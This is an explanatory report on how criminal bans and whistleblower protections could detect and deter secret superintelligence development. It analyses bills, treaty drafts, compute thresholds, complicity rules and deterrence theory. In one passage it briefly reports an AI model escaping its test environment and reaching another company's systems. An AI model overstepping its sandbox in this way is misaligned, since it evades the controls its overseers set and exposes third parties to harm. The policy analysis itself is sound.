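# Criminal Law and Whistleblowing as Tools for Detecting and Deterring Prohibited AI Development

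## How a criminal ban is meant to bring secret AI work to light

Several bills and draft treaties would forbid people to build certain artificial intelligence systems, mainly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some would send violators to prison. Prohibited AI development here means building, training or researching any system that a law or treaty forbids. A ban on such work is hard to enforce because a determined violator will work in secret. One way to detect violations is to rely on insiders, such as researchers, contractors, suppliers and officials, who learn of a project through their work and may report it. An insider who deliberately reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower. A developer who expects to be reported may never start. Criminal law supplies the threat of punishment and establishes that the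 work is wrongdoing.

### Why some people want a ban and others oppose it

An automated process sets the billions of numerical weights that determine how a large AI model behaves. No one can read off from these weights why the model made a given choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers are not on track to solve this problem before someone builds a superintelligence, and that human extinction could follow. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Since a superintelligence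 might do its damage before anyone could correct it, they want the prohibition to apply to training and research, well before release.

Opponents of a ban object on several grounds. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some in the technology industry oppose any compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), criticizes the best-known American bill for outlawing systems because of what they could do rather than any harm they have done, and argues that it would cover models the leading laboratories already build. Scher and his co-authors concede much of this. They write that their own plan gives up useful capabilities and the American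 lead, and opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They still prefer a worldwide ban because they consider the race more dangerous than any of these drawbacks.

### What chip monitoring can see

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of specialised chips, a data centre with enough power to run them, and staff with rare skills. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at roughly 4 × 10^24. Because the chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, proposals for verification (how parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it) tend to start with locating the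 chips, tracking new ones, and monitoring their use.

This kind of monitoring covers only projects above a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, limits its survey of methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors need not intrude on smaller ones.

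Better algorithms make this gap wider. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous capability would take one eighty-first as much compute after four years, so a training run that now occupies 10,000 chips would need about 120 of the same chips for the same length of time. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. A handful of researchers with a modest cluster can begin work on an idea like that, and monitoring power use would not detect them.

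Scher's group would monitor any cluster larger than sixteen top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and restrict the research itself. Checking on research mostly means finding out what people are working on, so the group proposes intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes. They find it somewhat reassuring that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

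### Prison, lawsuits and fines

Legislators can enforce the same prohibition with criminal, civil or administrative penalties. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving what the accused intended, knew or recklessly ignored, and a court can then send that person to prison. In a civil case, a public body or an injured party sues for money or a court order, and needs to show only that its version is more likely true than not. In an administrative case, a regulator finds the breach and sets the fine itself, subject to appeal. The labels vary between countries, and American statutes often call fines imposed by an agency "civil penalties".

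The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a ban without prison. Since 2 February 2025 its Article 5 has prohibited a list of manipulative, exploitative and surveillance practices. Since 2 December 2026 it has also prohibited systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent ("nudification") or child sexual abuse material. Violators face administrative fines of up to €35 million (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). For a large company the ceiling is higher, at 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

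According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, Article 5 applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. A company that only trains such a system and stores it does none of these things. Breaches therefore tend to happen in public. The day after the nudification ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but nobody needed an informant to find those sites. A secret training run is harder to discover because it has no customers to notice it.

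Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", including a program or a service, for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Directors and managers who consent to or connive at a company's offence are also guilty. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* briefing, the targets include AI models optimised to generate such material. The offence did not come into force when the Act became law, and the official text still marked it as "prospective" in August 2026.

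As of December 2026, bans on superintelligence had only been proposed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would allow up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. An earlier Senate bill on testing advanced systems would instead fine a company at least $1 million for each day it deployed one without complying, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. No government yet supports the draft treaties, including the one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

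### Whistleblowers and other sources

Suppose an engineer discovers that her employer is secretly training a banned model. If she tells the authority that enforces the ban, she is a whistleblower. If she sends the training logs to a newspaper without permission, she is a leaker, even if her motive is the same. If the employer is a government and she flees to a rival state with what she knows, she is a defector. If the police or an intelligence service has recruited her, and she stays in her job and passes on what she sees, perhaps for money or a lighter sentence, she is an informant. An inspector is an outsider with a legal right to look around, who may see only what the organization has not managed to hide.

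One person can hold more than one of these roles, but the law treats the roles very differently, and not all drafters define them the same way. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) defines a whistleblower as any individual who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development to the state where it takes place or to a trusted international agency. The reporter need not work on the project, and dangerous work need not be illegal. However, the definition does not cover an engineer who goes to a foreign embassy or the press, so the treaty's promise of protection does not either. This is a serious omission if the state where the work takes place is also running the project.

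Baker and colleagues likewise treat whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence work as separate layers of verification. They rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, a rating they do not give to most chip-based methods. They caution, however, that nobody knows how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal those accomplices are.

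### The argument in five steps

Spelled out in full, the reasoning that links a criminal ban to the exposure of secret projects runs as follows.

1. The law can state what is forbidden, clearly enough for people inside a project to recognise it.
2. A secret project needs people who know what it is.
3. Some of those people would rather report it than stay silent.
4. They can report without ruining themselves.
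5. Someone with the power to act can confirm the report, and does act on it.

Therefore detection is likely enough to deter most people from starting.

The conclusion depends on all of these steps, so doubts about them compound. If, for illustration, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody reports a given project, and a 50 per cent chance that the authorities confirm the report and act in time, the chance of detection by this route is 30 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI. Whether a 30 per cent chance deters a developer depends on the penalty, on what the developer hopes to gain, and on whether the developer believes the figure, because a project leader who is convinced of the staff's loyalty will go ahead even if that conviction is wrong.

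Chip monitoring can compensate for weak whistleblowing in very large projects, where a moderate chance of an employee report adds to an existing risk of detection. Insiders matter most in small projects, which chip monitoring misses, but these projects also have the fewest insiders and can choose them most carefully. Automation may further reduce the number of people who could report a secret project, as AI systems take over more of the work. Reason reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The claim that a secret project needs people who know what it is seems safe for the laboratories of 2026, which employ large staffs, but less safe for future ones.

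### Why it matters that the work is illegal

The link between illegality and reporting became a public issue in 2024 over agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the terms would in effect have barred them from criticising the company indefinitely, even using publicly known facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions.

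On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Nor did the law help much: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked the companies for four commitments:

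- to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish critics through their equity or other vested benefits;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

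Six of the letter's thirteen signers were anonymous. Of the five who still worked at one of the two companies, only one gave a name. The letter is decent evidence that some insiders will speak before any law makes the work a crime, and equally good evidence that they are afraid to. Thirteen signatures are weak evidence about the colleagues who did not sign.

Two years later, Sayidali and colleagues found that American law was still much as the signatories had described it. It generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. They cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen the danger and told a government body, it is unclear whether any statute would have protected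 that person.

A ban would let employees report that their employer is breaking the law by training a forbidden model. Without a ban, they might only be able to report that it is taking a reckless gamble, which is a judgement that colleagues can dispute and many statutes do not cover. Employees can be surer of an allegation of lawbreaking and can justify it to themselves more easily, which affects their willingness to report (step 3). Such an allegation also fits existing legal protections, which affects their safety (step 4).

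Most of that gain does not require prison, because a ban enforced by fines would also make the work illegal. Congress could even protect people who report the work without banning it. Pending bills would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one had broken a law. A criminal penalty adds a personal stake for everyone who took part. An engineer who has spent six months on a forbidden training run may hurry to report it before a colleague does, or may keep quiet for fear of confessing to a crime. Collecting evidence can itself be an offence where the law forbids possession. The British statute on image generators addresses this problem with a defence for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it.

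## What the crime would consist of

An insider can report a crime only if she can recognise it, so the wording of the offence matters long before any trial. Criminal lawyers divide an offence into the act the law forbids, the mental state of the person who commits it, the range of people who are liable, and the penalty. The act is the hardest part of a superintelligence ban to draft, because drafters have to describe a machine that has not yet been built, and current machines already come close to fitting some of the descriptions.

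### The parts of an offence

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers all of these parts in detail. ControlAI is a non-profit that warns of an extinction risk from superintelligence. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has since introduced the bill in the British Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

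Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits an offence by developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or by facilitating its development. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines while the activity continues. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model's weights, the code and the hardware, except anything investigators need as evidence.

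Criminal law ranks mental states by how blameworthy they are. A developer who sets out to build a superintelligence acts with intent. One who has another aim but is aware that the training run will produce a superintelligence acts with knowledge. One who is aware of a serious risk of that outcome and unreasonably goes ahead is reckless. One who never thought about the risk, although a reasonable person would have, is negligent, which is rarely enough for a serious crime.

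Both ControlAI's draft and the main American bill punish recklessness because a developer may produce a prohibited system without intending to. Developers train a model first and measure what it can do afterwards. If prosecutors had to prove intent, most plausible defendants would go free.

ControlAI's draft defines recklessness more broadly than usual. It also counts a person as reckless if they "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk and a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have held back. This includes people who never noticed the risk. English judges once applied a similar test to criminal damage. The House of Lords abandoned it in R v G (2003), a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and did not foresee that the building would burn. ControlAI's version is fairer than the old test because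 it compares experts with other experts, but someone could still face a life sentence over a risk they did not notice.

The draft also makes recklessness easier to prove. If the work materially improved certain dangerous skills, the court presumes that a substantial risk existed. If the developer ignored precautions the government had prescribed, that is enough to establish recklessness unless the defence has evidence to the contrary.

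Attempt matters more here than for most crimes because, if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a prosecution for the completed offence may come too late. American federal courts generally look for intent plus a "substantial step" towards the crime. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires the accused to have gone beyond mere preparation. Leasing a data centre would probably count as preparation, and starting the training run as an attempt. The English rule applies even to impossible crimes, so a developer whose method could never have worked might still be guilty. But attempt generally requires intent, so a laboratory that acts recklessly and stops halfway would not be guilty of it. ControlAI's proposal would close this gap by making the risky activity itself the crime, so prosecutors would not have to show that a superintelligence resulted.

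Rules on complicity determine which workers share guilt for a colleague's crime. Under American federal law, someone who aids a crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it, but only if the helper knows about the crime and means to further it. ControlAI's draft is much broader. Anyone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence also commits the offence. To avoid conviction, the participant must show all three of the following: that they did not intend to take part in such activities, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

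### Four ways to draw the line

The most direct way to define the forbidden system is by the result it could bring about. ControlAI's draft covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, refers to systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Such definitions match what people fear and do not go out of date when methods change. But an engineer on the project cannot check whether a system meets them, because no safe experiment could show that a model is able to overpower a police force. Two colleagues who agree on every test score may still disagree about whether it could, and by the time the answer is obvious, a report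 is unlikely to help.

Training compute is much easier to check. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Anyone who knows those two figures can work out whether a training run exceeds 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. S. 2938, the earlier Senate bill on testing advanced systems, sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket.

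A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continues, a budget of C operations will achieve after t years what would have taken C × 6^t operations at the start. After two years, a run just under the 10^25 threshold would match one that originally needed 36 times as much compute, or about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. To hold capability constant, legislators would have to halve the threshold every four to five months. At the slower, threefold rate, the two-year gain would be ninefold, and they would have to halve the threshold about every eight months. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, was below the threshold to begin with. At the sixfold rate, a run of the same size about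 six months later could match a 10^25 run from the time R1 was trained.

Congress could let an agency change the compute threshold. S. 2938 would allow a new definition if the Secretary of Energy proposed one and Congress approved it. American drug law goes further by letting the Attorney General temporarily ban a new substance without waiting for Congress, a power the Supreme Court upheld in Touby v. United States (1991). Congress created that power because chemists kept altering their products to stay just outside the list of banned substances. However, after two years of falling at the faster rate, the compute threshold would be about 2.8 × 10^23 operations, and many university groups and small companies that pose no threat today would be working above it.

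Restricting research can slow the ageing at its source. Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers better methods for training frontier models, methods for training across scattered sites or on consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Researchers generally know which of these they are working on, so they can recognise restricted work fairly easily. The article also covers a great deal of ordinary computer science, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually does the same for a harmless one.

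The one type of research ControlAI singles out for criminal punishment is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Staff would know whether anyone approves the plans. But a manager could get around the test by approving everything unread. ControlAI's section on dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the test for autonomy does not include that wording. The omission matters a lot because intentionally automating AI research would carry the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence.

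A prohibition can also be defined by an AI's dangerous capabilities. ControlAI's draft lists four skills that it treats as signs of approaching superintelligence: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Each counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human control. A model may lawfully have some skill of this kind, but developers must take precautions against improving it, such as filtering the training data. Anyone whose work is designed to improve it materially is treated as facilitating superintelligence, even if the work had a beneficial purpose or was incidental to other research. A security company that trained a model to break into networks unaided, to find its clients' weaknesses, could be committing a crime punishable by life imprisonment.

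Evaluators can measure traits like these, so an insider could report a specific, worrying test result. An increase is "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful on the available evidence. But experts would disagree about borderline cases, and a developer's guilt might depend on which experts the jury believed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, combining lines based on results, compute and traits. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan,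 2026), the introduced bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. An AI that only equalled a competent professional at a wide range of office work would have met the summary's definition but would not meet the bill's.

Both versions also have an alternative definition based on danger. In the summary, it covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the American government. The introduced version adds the destruction of humanity. A system needs to meet only one of the two definitions, so a catastrophically dangerous AI could qualify without being better than people at most things.

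The bill also bans systems well below superintelligence. It covers any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. According to Reason, these include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

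The crime would consist of developing, possessing, funding or deploying a prohibited AI system. Deployment would include use inside the company, so a laboratory could not avoid liability by keeping its model off the market. This definition would cover secret projects far better than Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which does not prohibit training or storing a system.

The bill would impose an immediate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before development and obtain approval before public release.

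Individuals who violate or try to circumvent the pause or the bans could "in some cases" face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution, in which the state ends a company's legal existence. Dissolution could affect reporting as well as deterrence, because an engineer who exposes her employer might wipe out her own shares and her colleagues' jobs along with the project.

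The sponsors argue that the companies' own admissions show they should not be left to regulate themselves. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar complained, in a statement from Sanders's Senate office, that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He also rejects voluntary commitments, arguing that other industries are not allowed to set their own tolerance for risk.

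Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that products already in use have the traits the bill describes. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the laboratories already possess banned systems. Companies might argue over whether a given speed-up is "great", but the ban on automating research has no such qualifier. Schlangen also notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI) only once and never defines it, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations.

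Casar answers the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomes the medical breakthroughs the technology may bring. That does not settle the point about traits, because a single trait is enough to make a system illegal, whatever its size. The sponsors may accept that the bill would cover current models. They describe those models as too powerful to control, and if they believe that, they would hardly want to exempt them. But a ban that covered every leading laboratory on its first day would leave whistleblowers little to reveal, because everyone would already know where the banned systems were. Insiders would become useful later, once the known laboratories had stopped, because they could report whether one had secretly resumed.

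A narrower law may have a better chance of passing than the full Act, which Cappelletti considers unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Congress. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Act, so his bill would have the same problem of definition. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Act's sponsors for taking the issue seriously but called for a more measured approach.

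The bill has support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed it. Their endorsements show that some people whom the law could send to prison want it to pass. But the endorsements are only mild evidence about who would report a crime, because endorsing a bill is much safer than reporting one's employer.

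### Existing crimes of making and researching

Legislators have often made it a crime to create something dangerous, even if the maker never uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to criminalise the activities it forbids, and the United States does so in 18 U.S.C. 229. No treaty imposes an equivalent requirement for the other offences in the table.

| Offence | Forbidden act | Prison sentence | Status |
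|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (United States, 18 U.S.C. 229) | Knowingly developing, producing, possessing or using one, or assisting someone who does | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies | In force |
| Nuclear weapons (United States, 42 U.S.C. 2122) | Knowingly taking part in developing one, or making or possessing one | 25 years to life | In force |
| Gene-edited embryos (China, Criminal Law, Article 336-1) | Implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years; 3 to 7 in especially serious cases | In force since March 2021 |
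| Child abuse image generators (Britain, Crime and Policing Act 2026) | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one | Up to 5 years | Enacted; still not in force in August 2026 |

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main American offence carries a heavier penalty, with a minimum of 25 years. A related statute, 18 U.S.C. 832, sets a 20-year maximum for helping the weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power.

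Chemical weapons law relies heavily on purpose because many toxic chemicals also have industrial or medical uses. Both the treaty and the American statute exempt chemicals intended for peaceful purposes, as long as the type and quantity fit that purpose. ControlAI rejects this approach for superintelligence and expressly rules out good intentions as a defence, because it fears a system that nobody could control, whatever its makers intended. A chemist with peaceful aims, by contrast, can keep a toxic substance in a locked store.

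Even the chemical weapons statute proved too broad. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a love rival's door knob, car and mailbox, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law did not reach such an ordinary local crime. A judge might similarly narrow a ban on work that "could lead to" superintelligence, but a developer would learn the limits of the law only after being charged.

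The Chinese offence has the most recognisable line of the four. It criminalises implanting an edited embryo but not editing one in a dish, and a nurse who witnesses the implantation can tell that it has taken place. China added the offence after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Because no specific crime existed at the time, a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. AI development has no obvious equivalent to implantation. The start of a large training run is perhaps the closest, since it happens on a particular day and many people take part, but developers do not yet know then what the model will be able to do.

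### Four people near a forbidden project

How well these definitions work depends on the people at the edges of a project, who are also the most likely to be able to report it. Suppose a company is secretly training a system with one of the banned traits.

An academic at another institution has published a method that halves the cost of training, and the company is using it. The American bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a *system*, so publishing the method would not by itself break it. She is not an accomplice either, because she knew nothing of the project and did not mean to help it. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to prevent research like hers. Her position under ControlAI's draft is unclear. If her method helped the company's model become much better at hacking, a prosecutor could argue that her work was "materially connected"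 with the improvement, which would trigger the presumption of a substantial risk. She could reply that a reasonable academic would have published too, and a jury might well agree, but few researchers would want to rely on that.

The technician who replaces failed chips in the company's data centre has seen neither the code nor the test results. American rules on complicity would probably protect him because he does not know about the crime. Under ControlAI's draft, he participates in activities that contribute to it and has to prove all three parts of the defence. He may be able to show truthfully that he intended nothing wrong and could not reasonably have known, but it is unclear what "all reasonable steps" would mean for someone in his job. English courts sometimes soften a burden of proof like this to protect the right to a fair trial, and the draft directs judges to consider the offender's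 role at sentencing. If he overhears something suspicious, each day he keeps working without reporting it weakens his defence. That could push him to report early, or lead him and his colleagues to avoid hearing anything suspicious. ControlAI would also require data-centre operators and other suppliers of computing power to report to the government if they know or suspect that a customer is using it for an offence, so his employer could have a reason to listen to him.

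If an investor has put $50 million into the company, prosecutors using the American bill would not have to prove complicity, because the bill forbids funding itself. Much would depend on what the investor knew. A pension fund that holds a small stake through an index has probably not been reckless about a secret project. A venture capitalist who sits on the board and has heard the head of research promise to automate the whole laboratory is at much greater legal risk. Investing from abroad may not protect an investor, since ControlAI's draft applies to people outside Britain who direct or materially influence work there, and courts could take funding decisions into account. Investors can be useful witnesses because they have access to a company's plans and most are less loyal to the project than its staff are.

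Finally, the chief executive has told her staff to keep the safety evaluations out of her inbox. If the offence required knowledge, prosecutors could rely on the doctrine of wilful blindness. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The case is easier if the offence requires only recklessness, because her instruction suggests that she was aware of the risk, and under ControlAI's draft the court must consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. An engineer's email to her about a troubling result is also evidence of what she knew, which gives a company with something to hide a reason to discourage such emails.

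| Person | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Probably not liable for the paper alone | Unclear; depends on the link to a dangerous skill |
| Technician | Probably not liable without knowledge | Liable unless all three parts of the defence succeed |
| Investor | Liable if at least reckless, because funding is a forbidden act | Liable if partly responsible for the offence |
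| Executive | Liable if at least reckless | Liable; ignored warnings count against her |

Without immunity for people who report, a broad offence would make detection harder, because more people would be liable and have reason to fear the police. A narrow offence would leave technicians and academics free to talk as ordinary witnesses. ControlAI tries to keep liability broad without deterring witnesses by offering immunity to certain people who report.

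### Vagueness and free speech

In the United States, a criminal law is unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide that for themselves. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the earlier crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was too much. A defendant under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could argue that "could lead to" superintelligence is even vaguer, because it requires a forecast about a technology on which experts disagree, and superintelligence has never existed.

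Prosecutors would have a decent reply. The bill names particular traits, and a court could confine the offence to those. The Johnson majority also made clear that it was not casting doubt on laws that apply a standard of risk to a defendant's actual conduct. Requiring a demanding mental state helps too, because someone who knows that the conduct is forbidden can hardly complain of a lack of warning. Recklessness gives less of this protection than knowledge or intent. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a more forgiving standard, under which a criminal law can be clear enough even if people need legal advice to understand it. AI companies can afford that advice, but most of their technicians cannot.

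Licensing would reduce the problem considerably. Once the new department existed, a company would need a charter and would have to submit its plans before development. A court would then decide whether the company had permission for the run, which is a much simpler question than whether a trait could lead to superintelligence. An engineer could check this too, provided that staff outside the legal department could see the permit. This is probably the best argument for combining a ban with licensing, although licences would not clarify the law during the pause, when nobody could get one.

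Free speech is a separate objection, and it is strongest against restrictions on research. Training a model is mostly conduct, which governments have wide powers to regulate, but publishing a method is speech. American courts have extended constitutional protection even to computer code, as the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals did in Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about encryption software. A law that punished an academic for describing a better training algorithm would restrict speech because of its content, and the government would have to show that a milder restriction could not prevent the harm.

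Existing laws on dangerous knowledge tend to be narrow for this reason. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. Someone who posts the same information publicly without that intent or knowledge does not commit the offence. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish expert advice given in coordination with foreign terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful activities, but distinguished it from independent speech. On that reasoning, Congress could probably punish a consultant who advises a secret AI project, but would have much more trouble punishing a professor who publishes a paper that the project later uses. Nuclear secrecy law is the main American precedent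 for going further, and its constitutionality is disputed.

British researchers would have less protection. The European Convention allows restrictions on expression that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security. ControlAI mentions the right to free expression only once, in its definition of the skill of manipulating people, and includes no exception for publishing research. An academic would have to rely on prosecutors' restraint and judges' reading of the Convention.

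Any ban on sharing research would also need an exception for people who report a violation. To convince an inspector that her employer is using a forbidden training method, an engineer may have to describe the method, attach the code and explain why it works.

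## Deterrence: when the threat of prison changes what developers do

A developer tempted to break a ban compares what the work might bring with what might happen if the authorities find out. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker turned that comparison into a model from which much later research on deterrence starts. In the article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumes that criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. The expected value of the crime is:

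EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is everything the offender gains from the crime (including satisfaction), f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the offender places on each result. Raising p or f makes the crime less attractive. So does a better-paid lawful job, because the offender then has more to give up.

Someone who is indifferent to risk considers only the expected sentence, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the length of the prison term. A 1 per cent chance of 20 years is an expected sentence of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A 20 per cent chance of 5 years is an expected sentence of 1 year, five times the first, even though the prison term is only a quarter as long. To match it with a 1 per cent chance of conviction, legislators would need a prison term of 100 years.

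Becker noticed that, because catching people is expensive, if offenders cared only about the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly. A superintelligence ban with a 20-year maximum sentence and hardly any investigators would be a policy of that kind.

### Why the chance of being caught matters more

The research gives little support to such a policy. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the near-certain threat of a short jail term persuaded many people to pay. Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group. But longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and neither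 of two studies found a convincing fall in offending when young people became liable to adult penalties. In one of those two studies, young men's estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, with no clear effect on their offending.

Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long prison sentence adds little deterrence, possibly none, and that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between the two.

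One explanation is that people who are arrested lose their jobs, their standing and the respect of their friends, whatever sentence follows. Suppose that, for a researcher, the other consequences of a conviction are as bad as five extra years in prison. The expected penalty is then equivalent to 0.25 years in prison under the 1 per cent threat and 2 years under the 20 per cent threat, eight times as much.

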